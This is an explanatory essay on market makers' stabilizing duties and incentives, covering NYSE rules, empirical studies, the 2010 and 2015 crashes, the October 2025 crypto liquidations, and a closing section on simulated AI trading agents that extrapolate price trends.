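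DMMs also received a new tool, a hidden schedule of how many shares they would trade at various prices. The SEC observed that this let them trade at advantageous prices with minimal risk, and added nothing to the depth that other traders could see. Under the SEC's standard, an exchange may reward market makers, but not out of proportion to their services. The SEC was unsure whether the balance was right, so it approved some of the main provisions only as a pilot and asked for more evidence. The standard protects the public from excessive rewards to DMMs, but it also permits rewards too small to keep a dealer buying in a crash.

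### What technology caused and what rule-makers chose

NYSE attributed most of the change to technology, arguing that computers had made it difficult or impossible for anybody to gain an advantage from standing in the right place at the right time. It called the negative obligation "an outmoded vestige of trading in a wholly different market environment". The SEC agreed that the specialists' advantage had shrunk but did not think it had disappeared.

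Technology made it cheap to open a rival market and to send prices to everyone at once. After that, no rule could easily have preserved the floor's monopoly on information. But the SEC chose to require pricing in pennies and to protect only the prices that traders could reach automatically. NYSE chose to give specialists' algorithms an early look at orders in 2006 and to take it away in 2008. An electronic exchange can give a dealer an early look at least as easily as a trading floor can.

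Congress partly foresaw this in 1975, when it removed the statutory limit on specialists' trading. A Senate report suggested that the restriction might become unnecessary if market makers competed actively and specialists lost their trading advantages. That reasoning applied only to the negative obligation, because competition can protect customers from a greedy dealer but doesn't fund a dealer's buying after its competitors have left.

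The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes Amending NYSE Rule 104* (2013) restored some of the lost privilege. It let DMMs on the floor see individual waiting orders again, including the price, the size and the firm that had entered them, unless the trader had chosen to hide them. The SEC had rejected a similar proposal the year before. So a regulator can still give market makers information in return for a duty, but it then has to police the conduct that led to the 2004 settlements.

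### Do paid duties make markets better?

Economists long doubted that requiring market makers to stabilize prices improved markets. Stoll (1998), in *Reconsidering the Affirmative Obligation of Market Makers*, wrote that they had found little evidence of a benefit, and that competition between markets made dealers less willing to stabilize prices. Later research is more favorable to paid duties, although most of it concerns small stocks or ordinary trading days.

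On the Paris stock exchange, a company with thinly traded shares could arrange for a dealer to maintain a market in them. Venkataraman and Waisburd, in *The Value of the Designated Market Maker* (2006), found that companies with such a dealer had better markets for their shares. When a company announced that it was getting one, its shares rose on average nearly 5% more than expected.

However, these companies chose to have a dealer, and they were younger, smaller and less volatile than the rest. A company might hire a dealer just when its prospects are improving. But Venkataraman and Waisburd found that share prices rose more where liquidity improved more, which suggests that the dealer caused some of the gain. It also makes sense that less volatile companies were more likely to hire a dealer, because a promise to quote tight prices costs the dealer least when prices hardly move.

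Studies of other European exchanges support this. *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality* (Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng, 2017) cites work by Anand, Tanggaard and Weaver on Stockholm and by Menkveld and Wang on Amsterdam among the evidence that share prices rise when companies announce a designated dealer. In Amsterdam, the dealers took part in more of the trading on days when spreads were wide. Their gross profits changed little on average but became more volatile. Both findings are what one would expect if the contract made them trade on days when they would have preferred not to.

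In Toronto, voluntary market makers tend to concentrate on the largest and most liquid stocks. After the exchange introduced stronger incentives for assigned market makers in less active stocks, their participation in trades through waiting orders almost doubled in the average such stock. Quoted spreads in those stocks fell by 30%, with no harm to large stocks. Duties therefore seem to help most where few dealers would make markets without them.

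#### Two trading halts in one week

NYSE is a better test, because its companies do not choose whether to have a DMM. On 8 July 2015 a technical fault stopped trading on the exchange for more than three and a half hours, while other exchanges continued to trade the same stocks. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth Before, During and After* (2016) compares spreads in the minutes around the halt. The average spread on NYSE-listed stocks rose 47%, from 18.3 to 26.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or from 1.8 to 2.7 cents on a $10 share. Spreads on stocks listed on Nasdaq, the main rival exchange, rose by less than 2%.

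Average depth, the value of the shares bid for and offered at the best prices, fell by 20%, from $87,659 to $69,712. In the smallest NYSE-listed stocks, spreads rose by 51% but depth held up, so people could still trade the usual amounts if they accepted worse prices. In the largest stocks, spreads rose less, but depth fell.

Another American exchange, whose liquidity providers were volunteers, halted trading in the same week because of an unrelated fault. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017), in *Designated market makers still matter*, used the two halts as a natural experiment. Liquidity stayed the same when the volunteers disappeared but fell across the whole market when the DMMs did. They concluded that DMMs improve liquidity significantly even though their formal obligations are mild.

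The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing the DMMs, because much else disappeared with them. Bessembinder and colleagues point out that NYSE was also the listing exchange and traditionally where most new information entered prices. Some trading firms had also placed their computers near its machines. Still, spreads widened more in stocks where DMMs had done more of the trading, which supports Clark-Joseph and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it.

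#### Twenty more minutes a day

Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng avoided this problem by using a threshold in NYSE's rules. A DMM's quoting minimum is 15% if the stock traded fewer than a million shares a day in the previous month and 10% otherwise, a difference of about twenty minutes a day. A stock that trades 990,000 shares a day in one month and 1,010,000 in another is almost the same stock in both, but its DMM has a heavier duty after the first.

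Bessembinder and colleagues studied 756 stocks that crossed the threshold between September 2009 and December 2013. Under the heavier duty, the stocks had narrower spreads, greater depth, more efficient prices and higher returns. The researchers found no significant effect when they repeated the test with imaginary thresholds at 500,000 and 1.5 million shares, as expected if the duty caused the differences.

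Surprisingly, the prices investors received improved in trades away from NYSE but not in trades on it. The researchers think that a DMM's quotes force traders elsewhere to compete harder. That is plausible, but it means the duty worked through other people's reactions, which could be quite different in a crash. The researchers also could not be sure that DMMs would have quoted any less without the rule.

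According to the study's 2018 draft, NYSE's incentives for DMMs rise at the threshold along with the duties. The study therefore tests a heavier duty combined with better pay, which makes it useful evidence about that bargain but weak evidence for imposing a duty without compensation.

#### The closed trading floor in 2020

NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19. A limited reopening followed on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) compared how affected stocks and a control group changed around the closure. Spreads and pricing errors grew in the affected stocks relative to the control group. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works, put the increase in pricing errors at 2–6%.

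Roesch's explanation is that people on the floor pass on information that electronic trading can't, and that clients can give floor brokers some freedom in how to carry out an order. Neither reason has much to do with the stabilizing duty. DMM firms kept their duties and worked remotely during the closure, so it tested the value of having people on the floor. The halts of 2015 are more relevant to a duty that software might carry.

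*Vestigial Tails?*, which compares the closing auctions of NYSE and Nasdaq, is less favorable to the trading floor. Both exchanges publish estimates of the closing price in the last minutes of the day. NYSE leaves floor brokers' orders out of its estimates until 3:55 p.m. Before then, its estimates missed the final price by more than 105 basis points, or more than ten cents on a $10 share, compared with 10 basis points, or one cent, on Nasdaq.

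Nasdaq and NYSE have drawn opposite conclusions, each in its own favor. In *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* (2020), Mackintosh, then Nasdaq's chief economist, disputed that designated market makers calm markets under stress. NYSE published a study claiming that its floor traders save investors millions of dollars a day, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (2020). But the same article noted that NYSE had not lost a significant share of trading while its floor was closed.

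A stabilizing duty matters most when many prices fall at once. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, found that designated market makers supplied liquidity when a single stock plunged but consumed it when several plunged together.

### When a duty is worth its cost

Bessembinder, Hao and Lemmon argue in *Why Designate Market Makers?* that forcing a dealer to charge a half-spread of 3 cents when it needs 8 to break even can make people better off overall. Their argument depends on what kind of cost the spread covers.

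Suppose four traders in ten are informed and each costs the dealer 20 cents a share, so the dealer needs a half-spread of 8 cents to break even. A saver would gain 5 cents a share by selling today instead of waiting, but trading would cost her 8 cents, so she doesn't trade and the gain is lost. Yet the 8 cents only covers the dealer's losses to informed traders, which are those traders' profits, so it moves money from one group of traders to another without paying for any labor or machinery.

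Now suppose a rule holds the half-spread to 3 cents. The saver sells and is 2 cents a share better off, and the dealer receives 3 cents a share from her it would not otherwise have had. Together they gain the 5 cents. The dealer still loses 5 cents a share on its usual mix of customers, so somebody has to compensate it. That compensation is also a transfer.

Bessembinder, Hao and Lemmon give another reason for limiting the spread. Cheaper trading makes it more profitable to research a company, so more traders become informed and the price reflects new information sooner. But the increase in informed traders also raises *m* in the break-even formula, so whoever compensates the dealer has to pay more.

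The argument weakens when the spread covers real costs. A dealer that holds a falling stock overnight bears a risk that somebody has to bear and ties up capital that could be useful elsewhere. If this costs 8 cents a share, a rule that causes a trade worth 5 cents a share to the saver wastes 3 cents a share. In a crash, the dealer can't easily tell how much of its spread covers such costs and how much covers losses to informed traders. The case for a tight limit on spreads is therefore clearer on an ordinary day in a small stock than on a day like 19 October 1987.

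van Kervel and Larrain (2025) describe a reason for subsidies that does not depend on informed traders. Low trading costs attract more participants, whose orders make trading cheaper for everyone else, while in an illiquid market the process runs in reverse. Individual investors have little reason to take this benefit to others into account, so a market left to itself may have too little liquidity.

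A duty taxes some traders to subsidize others, even if it increases the total gain from trading. Under the old bargain, traders paid the tax through wider spreads on calm days. Someone who traded 10,000 shares at an extra cent each paid an extra $100. A fund that sold a million shares in a crash at a half-spread of 5 cents instead of 40 saved $350,000.

Paying for the duty through everybody's spread can be seen as insurance, since anyone might need to sell in a crash, but some people are much more likely to need it than others. Funds that have borrowed heavily must sell when prices fall, while someone saving for retirement can usually wait. If the saver's small payments make it cheaper for the fund to sell in a crash, the fund also has a reason to borrow more. This is a strong objection to charging everybody, but a weaker one if the people who benefit pay directly.

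European companies that hire a dealer for their own shares come close to this. Their shareholders pay the fee and benefit from the higher share price. *Market Making Obligations and Firm Value*, the successor to the paper by Bessembinder, Hao and Lemmon, predicts that such contracts are most valuable for small, young, growing companies and for those about which some traders know much more than others. It also notes that American rules prohibited these contracts. The fee has to cover the dealer's expected losses to informed traders, so the companies with the most to gain may also pay the highest fees.

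A company has good reason to pay for narrower spreads in its own shares. It has less reason to pay a dealer to keep buying while the whole market falls, because much of the benefit goes to holders of other shares, who would face fewer forced sales. An exchange or a public authority would probably have to organize that payment and require everyone who benefits to contribute.

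## What happened to liquidity in the 2010 flash crash and later breakdowns

Most evidence for paid duties comes from ordinary days or from trouble confined to one exchange or stock. Electronic markets have also had breakdowns in which many prices fell within minutes, and market makers' duties differed across these breakdowns. On 6 May 2010, nobody in the American futures market had a duty to make a market. On 24 August 2015, NYSE's designated market makers had such a duty. On 10 October 2025, crypto market makers had private contracts at most.

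### The futures sale of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been unsteady all day because of bad economic news from Europe. In the afternoon the Dow Jones index plunged until it was down 1,010 points, or about 9%, on the day, and then rebounded just as quickly, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). CME Group owns the Chicago exchange where the plunge began.

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, jointly wrote the official account. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), they released their full findings on 30 September 2010.

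Their account starts with the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was then worth about $55,000. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

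The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 50,000 contracts had changed hands, its target for the next minute would have been 4,500. A seller that keeps to a small share of the trading doesn't usually move the price much, but this approach works only if heavy trading means that there are many buyers.

On 6 May, much of the trading was between high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade thousands of times a day and rarely hold anything for long. Suppose the program sells one contract to one of these firms, and the contract is then resold until it has passed through ten of them. The exchange records at least ten trades, so a program that measures volume sells more, even though the contract still has no lasting owner.

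The staff found that in the fourteen seconds before 2:45:27, fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. That was about $57 million of demand in one of the busiest markets in the world. The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes and had 40,000 left to sell.

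Then the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. It was set to do this whenever the next cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a given level, would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, about half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it did every morning.

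The price stabilized when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the plunge. The five-second pause interrupted the selling and gave buyers time to post bids, without requiring anyone to buy. The timing suggests that the pause contributed to the recovery, but one event can't prove it.

### What the fast traders did with their holdings

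In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every regular E-mini trade in the main trading hours of 3–6 May, with codes showing which account was on each side. They used the three days before the crash to pick out accounts that bought and sold all day but kept their holdings small relative to how much they traded. An account therefore stayed in the group even if it behaved differently on 6 May.

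The 16 most active of these accounts were classed as high-frequency traders. The others were slower intermediaries that traded in much the same way on a smaller scale.

| | Fast traders | Slower intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts active on an average day, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of trading volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest combined position | about 4,000 contracts | 1,500 contracts |

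While the price was falling, long-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more E-mini contracts than they bought. Intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, less than a fifth of that difference. Most of the rest went to traders who probably sold shares or funds at the same time to profit from the price gap between the E-mini and the stock market. These traders supported the E-mini but passed the selling on to the stock market.

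The fast traders bought at first, but shortly before the pause they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts. The price fell considerably further as they sold. The slower intermediaries held what they had bought until after the pause.

Kirilenko and colleagues also compared changes in holdings with changes in price, second by second. In seconds when the price fell, the slower intermediaries tended to buy, as a textbook market maker does, while the fast traders tended to sell. During the plunge, the slower group's pattern changed, but the fast traders' did not change significantly. The comparison can't show whether the trades caused the price changes or responded to them.

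Fast traders kept trading during the crash much as they did on other days, though their share of the volume fell somewhat. They never held many contracts on any day. The data leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they can't show who cancelled bids as the order book emptied.

A duty to stay present would therefore have changed less than one might expect, because a firm can stay in the market all afternoon while selling everything it buys within seconds. The market lacked anyone willing to hold about 34,000 contracts for half an hour. These were worth about $1.9 billion, so each further fall of 1% would have cost their owners $19 million, or a little over $1.2 million each if fifteen firms had split them equally. Large trading firms could probably have afforded this, and they might have made money because the price recovered quickly, but nobody knew at 2:44 that it would.

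The duty would also have had to specify whether the firms could hedge, that is, take an opposite position elsewhere to cancel the risk. A firm required to buy E-minis could comply and immediately sell the same value of shares, but this would only move the price fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

A dealer that has to keep quotes in the book also risks selling to faster traders just before the price rises. On the three ordinary days, the fast traders made 34% of the purchases in which a buyer accepted the best offer. They made nearly 58% of those purchases among the last 100 contracts before that offer price rose, and only 15% among the first 100 at the new price. It seems they could often tell that the price was about to rise and bought the last contracts at the old price from slower traders who had not yet updated their offers. A dealer with a duty to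 quote is very exposed to this speed-based adverse selection unless its own computers are as fast, and an AI agent that needs a few seconds to think would do badly.

### Shares that sold for a penny

The E-mini was already recovering when the worst trades in individual stocks took place. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Some shares of well-known companies sold for a penny.

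Many market makers on stock exchanges had a duty to keep a bid and an offer in the book, but the rules let them quote far from the current price. They met the duty with stub quotes, such as a bid of one cent. In the invented company's order book, selling 1,000 shares brought in $9,954. If only a one-cent stub bid had remained, the seller would have received $10.

Some of the sellers were small investors with stop-loss orders. An investor who owns a share at $40 and wants to limit the loss might tell a broker to sell if the price falls to $36. Once it does, the instruction becomes an order to sell at whatever price is available, which on that afternoon could be almost nothing.

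NYSE's safeguards may have contributed. The exchange switched fast-falling stocks from automatic to slower trading so that its market makers could look for buyers. But other exchanges could then ignore NYSE's quotes for those stocks, and many orders went to trading venues with hardly any bids.

Market makers already had a formal duty to quote, but a better one would have changed the outcome. Later that year, regulators banned stub quotes, which are bids and offers priced too far from the market to be meant for trading. Even a dealer that always bids for 100 shares at 8% below the last sale lets the price fall by 60% after eleven sales if there are no other bids. Such a limit would still have slowed the fall, and a delay of a few seconds was enough to bring buyers back to the E-mini.

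After the crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. This helped the people who had sold for pennies, but it also taught dealers that a purchase made during a panic might be cancelled, and they remembered this in 2015.

### Arguments about the cause

Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, wrote as a CFTC commissioner that there had been "no one culprit". Others thought the staff had put too much weight on the mutual fund company. CME Group replied that the company's sale was a legitimate hedge, that it made up less than 9% of trading while it lasted, and that more than half of it took place while prices were rising. The staff's own numbers support the last point, since the program sold only 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the pause. The market absorbed the other 40,000 while recovering, so it was not simply overwhelmed by one seller.

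Researchers also disagreed about how the program traded. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that it only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders specified a price and half were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. They also suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest fund that tracks the same index may have broken during the crash.

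In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. They said that for part of 6 May 2010 his orders made up at least a fifth of all E-mini sell orders in the book. He pleaded guilty the following year. He had cancelled the orders some minutes before the pause, and they probably did not cause much of the final plunge.

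Why so few bids were left when the fall got worse matters more for a stabilizing duty than who started it. A ban on spoofing deals with people like Sarao, and a rule against amplifying a fall might have made the mutual fund company's program slow down as the price dropped. But neither would have let the intermediaries hold more contracts, and another large sale could have used up their capacity on a different day.

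The possible break in the link between E-mini and fund prices matters more, because a buyer in one market helps the other only while traders can compare the two prices and trade on the difference. In 2015, that comparison failed for hundreds of funds at once.

### How price bands work

After the flash crash, the exchanges and the SEC introduced automatic halts for individual shares and funds. The system in force since 2013, limit up-limit down, prohibits trades outside a band around a reference price, which is normally the average price of trades in the previous five minutes.

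For a large company's share priced above $3, the band was 5% either side of the reference price during most of the day. In the first fifteen and last twenty-five minutes it was 10%, because prices usually move more then. Suppose the invented company counts as large and its share has a reference price of $10.00 at 9:40 a.m. The share can trade between $9.00 and $11.00. If the best offer falls to $9.00, the share enters a limit state, and buyers have fifteen seconds to buy all the shares offered at that price. If they don't, and the sellers don't cancel, the share's main exchange halts trading everywhere for at least five minutes and then holds an auction.

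Unlike a market maker, the price band needs no capital, can't go bankrupt, and works without anyone's consent. But it doesn't supply a buyer, and its two widths made it harder for prices to recover than to fall.

| Time | Reference price | Width of band | Lowest permitted price | Highest permitted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40 a.m. | $10.00 | 10% | $9.00 | $11.00 |
| 9:46 a.m., after a fall | $9.00 | 5% | $8.55 | $9.45 |

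One market maker described prices as taking an elevator down and the stairs up. A $10 share could fall to $9 in one step before 9:45 a.m., but to get back to $10 after 9:45, it had to stop at $9.45. If sellers didn't appear there within fifteen seconds, trading halted again.

The band could also start at the wrong price level. If a fund had not yet traded, its first reference price was the midpoint between its opening bid and offer. For a fund worth $10 whose only opening bid was $6.00 and whose best offer was $10.02, the midpoint would be $8.01 and the highest permitted price about $8.81. A buyer who tried to pay $10 could then cause a halt.

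### The morning of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in foreign markets, investors sent a flood of orders to sell American shares at the opening. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary of the SEC staff's research note about that day. The E-mini had fallen by its overnight limit of 5%, and the exchange paused it from 9:25 until 9:30. SPY, the most heavily traded fund, which holds the shares in the S&P 500, opened 5.2% lower and was down 7.8% within five minutes. By 9:40 it had risen above its opening price.

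NYSE's designated market makers had a general duty to keep their markets orderly and a specific duty to open their stocks. On an average day in 2015, they had opened 98% of NYSE's securities by 9:35. On 24 August, they had opened only 54% by 9:40 and 71% by 9:45, according to *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), which NYSE published. Stocks that had not yet opened on NYSE could still trade on other exchanges.

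NYSE's rules let a DMM open trading late when buyers and sellers are badly out of balance, and waiting can attract enough buyers for a better price, so the delay was not simply a failure of duty. NYSE reported that DMMs put 6.4 times the usual amount of money into the opening auctions. The exchange's own figure doesn't show how much further prices would have fallen without that money, but it suggests that the duty did lead DMMs to buy.

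DMMs normally had to publish an expected price range before opening a stock far from its last close, then wait at least three minutes. NYSE also lifted that requirement on 24 August to open stocks faster, as its rules allowed on very volatile days. Traders elsewhere therefore had less information about where unopened stocks would trade.

The late openings made the S&P 500 understate the fall in share prices. Its publisher calculated the index from prices on each company's main exchange and used Friday's closing price for any stock that had not opened there. The official index therefore fell by only 5.2%, when the shares in it had lost about 8% at prices on all markets. A 7% fall in the index would have stopped trading in the entire stock market for fifteen minutes, but this safeguard did not operate because the index included out-of-date prices. A duty on software to buy when the index falls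 by 7% would have failed for the same reason.

Price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Exchange-traded funds and similar products accounted for more than 1,050 of them. But InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* quotes the SEC's finding that 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. On NYSE Arca, the electronic exchange that listed most of these products, 79 of them had at least five halts each. More than 60% of all halts came when prices were rising, mostly after the bands narrowed at 9:45.

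### How halts separated funds from their holdings

An exchange-traded fund normally trades at about the value of the shares it owns, because dealers profit from any difference. If a fund share trades at $23 and the holdings behind it are worth $25, a dealer can buy the fund share and sell the holdings short, which means borrowing and selling them. It can later exchange the fund share for the holdings and return them to the lender. The dealer earns $2, and its purchases push the fund's price back towards $25.

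To make this trade, a dealer needs a reliable value for the holdings and a way to sell them. On 24 August, some of the shares had not opened on NYSE and others were halted. More than 2,000 securities were also under a rule that bars short sellers from selling at the best bid after a 10% fall. A dealer could buy the fund at $23 but might not be able to sell a fifth of the holdings, and could not be sure whether the holdings as a whole were worth $25 or $22. It made sense to bid much less than $23 or not to bid. When the fund's price then fell out of its band, trading in the fund halted too, and dealers could not count on reselling it.

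The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) includes a comparison by Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, of three funds that track the S&P 500. The spreads of SPY and a similar fund from Vanguard were about six times wider than usual that morning. Trading in the third fund, from iShares, was halted twice, and between the halts its spread rose to more than 250 times the average. Spreads on the E-mini were only about 50% wider than usual at the time.

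All three funds owned nearly the same shares, so bad news about companies can't explain the difference. Uncertainty about the S&P 500's value can't explain it either, because anyone could check the E-mini price. The halts probably made matters worse by trapping dealers and interrupting the flow of prices, although a fund that already had few bids was also more likely to halt. Cornerstone described its work as preliminary and did not try to separate the two effects.

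The late openings on NYSE can't be the whole explanation either. QQQ, a large fund that owned only Nasdaq-listed shares, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, even though all of those shares opened on time at 9:30.

The ICI, the trade association of American investment funds, blamed the trading rules, not the design of the funds. This conclusion suited its members, but the heads of two exchange companies agreed, even though their own rules were among those at fault. Exchanges have since corrected several of these rules. According to Global X, a fund company, the first reference price of the day is now normally the previous day's closing price, and shares no longer trade for brief periods without price bands.

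### Why market makers withdrew

In the first minutes after the opening, the number of shares displayed near the best prices was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for funds. NYSE hired the consulting firm McKinsey to ask market makers why. Many said they had wanted to buy more but something had prevented them. The obstacles they named were real, even if one would expect market makers to give the exchange that answer. Some of the obstacles were the same as in 2010.

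A dealer that buys a fund usually hedges by selling something similar, such as E-mini futures. With the futures paused before the opening and many shares not trading or under short-selling limits, the dealer had to keep the whole risk. Some dealers also feared that the entire market would halt, leaving them unable to sell what they had bought for an unknown time.

Trading systems normally look for price differences of a few hundredths of a percent. When a system finds one ten times larger than any it has seen, a broken data feed is a more likely explanation than a real bargain. Many systems probably shut themselves down for this reason until a person had checked the prices. The staff's inquiry into the 2010 crash had found the same caution. This caution is good engineering for each firm, so AI agents would probably have similar safeguards. But if every firm's system stops at about the same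 threshold, the market loses its buyers when prices are furthest from what anyone believes is right.

An SEC rule requires firms with direct access to an exchange to set automatic limits on their orders, at levels the firms choose. Some firms reached their limits that morning, and their systems could not bid again until someone overrode the limit by hand. The rule protects the market from a malfunctioning program, but it also stops a program that is correctly buying heavily in a crash.

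Exchanges could cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, and the cancellation rules did not match the price bands. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a market maker that buys 100 shares of a fund at $96.00 and sells them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If the fund recovers to $103.00 and the exchange cancels only the purchase, the market maker owes 100 shares that now cost $10,300 to buy, which turns its profit into a loss of $690. At 9:35 on 24 August, market makers could not know that the exchanges would cancel very few trades that day.

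A duty to keep bidding can overcome some of these reasons for withdrawing more easily than others. A firm under such a duty can arrange a second source of data, set higher limits for emergencies and have somebody ready to approve them, and regulators could check these arrangements in advance. But no firm can promise to hedge in a closed market, and only the exchange can promise that trades will stand. When NYSE asked about stronger obligations for market makers, one market participant answered that these were "probably the quickest way to get them to exit the market". A market maker said that no incentive was large enough to justify risking a firm's solvency. Another participant doubted that dealers would buy more even if they could hedge freely.

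Market makers have an interest in opposing such obligations because they would bear the cost, but the earlier calculation about bad days and calm days supports their position. Wilson and colleagues concluded that better pay would increase liquidity only slightly in a crash, and that regulators might also have to change the rules that had kept market makers out.

The fall in displayed liquidity on 24 August gives a faint hint that DMMs made a difference. Over the whole day, the number of shares at the best prices was 35% lower than in July for the 100 leading NYSE stocks and 50% lower for the 100 leading Nasdaq stocks, which had no DMMs. But these are different companies, and the figures come from NYSE. In the funds, where most of the damage occurred, a stricter duty to quote would have forced dealers to guess at values they couldn't observe and keep positions they couldn't hedge. Correcting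 the bands, the opening procedures and the rules for cancelling trades would probably have helped more, and would have made any later duty cheaper for dealers to meet.

### Forced selling in crypto markets on 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices collapsed within hours. At the lowest point, Bitcoin had lost more than a tenth of its value and many smaller tokens had lost more than half. CoinGlass, a data company, counted about $19 billion of forced liquidations in 24 hours, the most it had recorded.

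In a forced liquidation, an exchange closes a customer's position because the customer's collateral is nearly gone. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and uses it to buy $10,000 of perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a token and never expire. A 10% fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange's software sells the contracts a little before that point. The sale pushes the price down and brings other customers closer to liquidation. The same thing happened in the earlier example of the fund with borrowed money, except that the fund could choose when during the day to sell. The $19 billion is the total size of the positions closed, and the customers' own losses were smaller.

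Market makers could have slowed the loop by buying what the exchanges were selling. Instead, order books became very thin, particularly for small tokens, so market makers as a group must have cancelled many of their bids or moved them to much lower prices. It is much harder to establish which firms left and which stayed, because the large offshore exchanges publish prices and quantities without names, and no regulator had an audit trail of the whole market like the one Kirilenko and colleagues used.

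Crypto market makers on these exchanges had no duties comparable to those in NYSE's Rule 104. Some had contracts with an exchange, which charged them lower fees if they quoted enough. Others had contracts with the company behind a token, which often lent them tokens to trade with. These contracts commonly set targets for the spread, the quantity and the share of time that quotes must be present. A target of 95% over a 30-day month allows 36 hours of absence, so a market maker could have left for the entire crash and still met it. Similarly, a DMM can meet its quoting minimum during a quiet morning.

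The exchanges' rules gave market makers another reason to leave. When a customer's losses exceed the collateral and the exchange's reserve can't cover the difference, many exchanges close other customers' profitable positions. This is called auto-deleveraging, and several exchanges used it that day. A market maker might own $10 million of a token and hedge it by selling $10 million of perpetual futures. As the price falls, the market maker loses on the token and gains on the futures. If the exchange closes $6 million of the futures, the market maker is left with $6 million of unhedged tokens in a collapsing market. It will probably stop bidding, and it may start selling.

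Prices also diverged between exchanges, as fund prices had diverged from the value of their holdings in 2015. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own market's prices, so some customers faced liquidation because of the drop there. The exchange later paid about $283 million in compensation.

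A contract with hourly targets and a minimum quantity might have kept more bids in the small tokens, where one or two firms often provide most of the liquidity. It could hardly have absorbed the selling across the whole market, because the firms would have needed billions of dollars on the right exchanges when moving money between exchanges was slow. A market maker also can't plan to keep buying if the exchange may cancel its hedges halfway through. An exchange that wanted market makers to promise to keep buying would have to leave their hedges alone and find someone else to bear the losses that auto-deleveraging now passes on to market makers.

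## How AI trading agents behave when markets fall

AI agents do too little trading for any real crash to show how they behave in one. Researchers have instead used simulated markets, where they can see every order and repeat the same fall with different agents. Some of these agents are language models, which read a description of the market and write an order. Others are trained by reinforcement learning, which means they start with no knowledge and learn a strategy by trial and error, repeating whatever earned a reward. The two kinds of agent go wrong in different ways.

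### Language models that expect trends to continue

Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 language models in *Dissecting AI Trading*. In the simplest sessions, 20 copies of one model traded a single stock with each other for 20 rounds. Each copy began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest a round, and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, which averages 0.7. Since 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 a round, a share was worth 14. The experimenters told the agents this and promised to buy every share for 14 at the end.

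On average across the models, the price still rose well above 14 in the early rounds and then fell back, as it often does when people play the same game. But the models differed greatly. The table shows the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference.

| Earlier model | Typical error | Later model | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
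| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 |

Later models often did better, but not always. Llama 4 Maverick, with an error of 2.9, did worse than Llama 3.3. All of these models are now old, and the finding most likely to last is that a routine change of model can turn a calm market into a bubble, or the reverse.

The bubbles grew because the agents expected recent price changes to continue. When the price rose 10% in one round, their forecasts of the return over the next ten rounds were 4 to 6 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical controls. Because the asset's value was fixed at 14, a rise should have made them expect a fall. The same estimate implies that a 10% drop would lower their forecasts by as much, although most of the mispricing was upward.

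The agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than people do. Many human investors expect prices to fall but do nothing, out of inertia or because they haven't looked at their account. This inaction helps stabilize prices, and an agent that trades on every forecast removes that effect. However, the agents tended to sell shares that had risen since they bought them and keep those that had fallen, which should dampen price movements a little.

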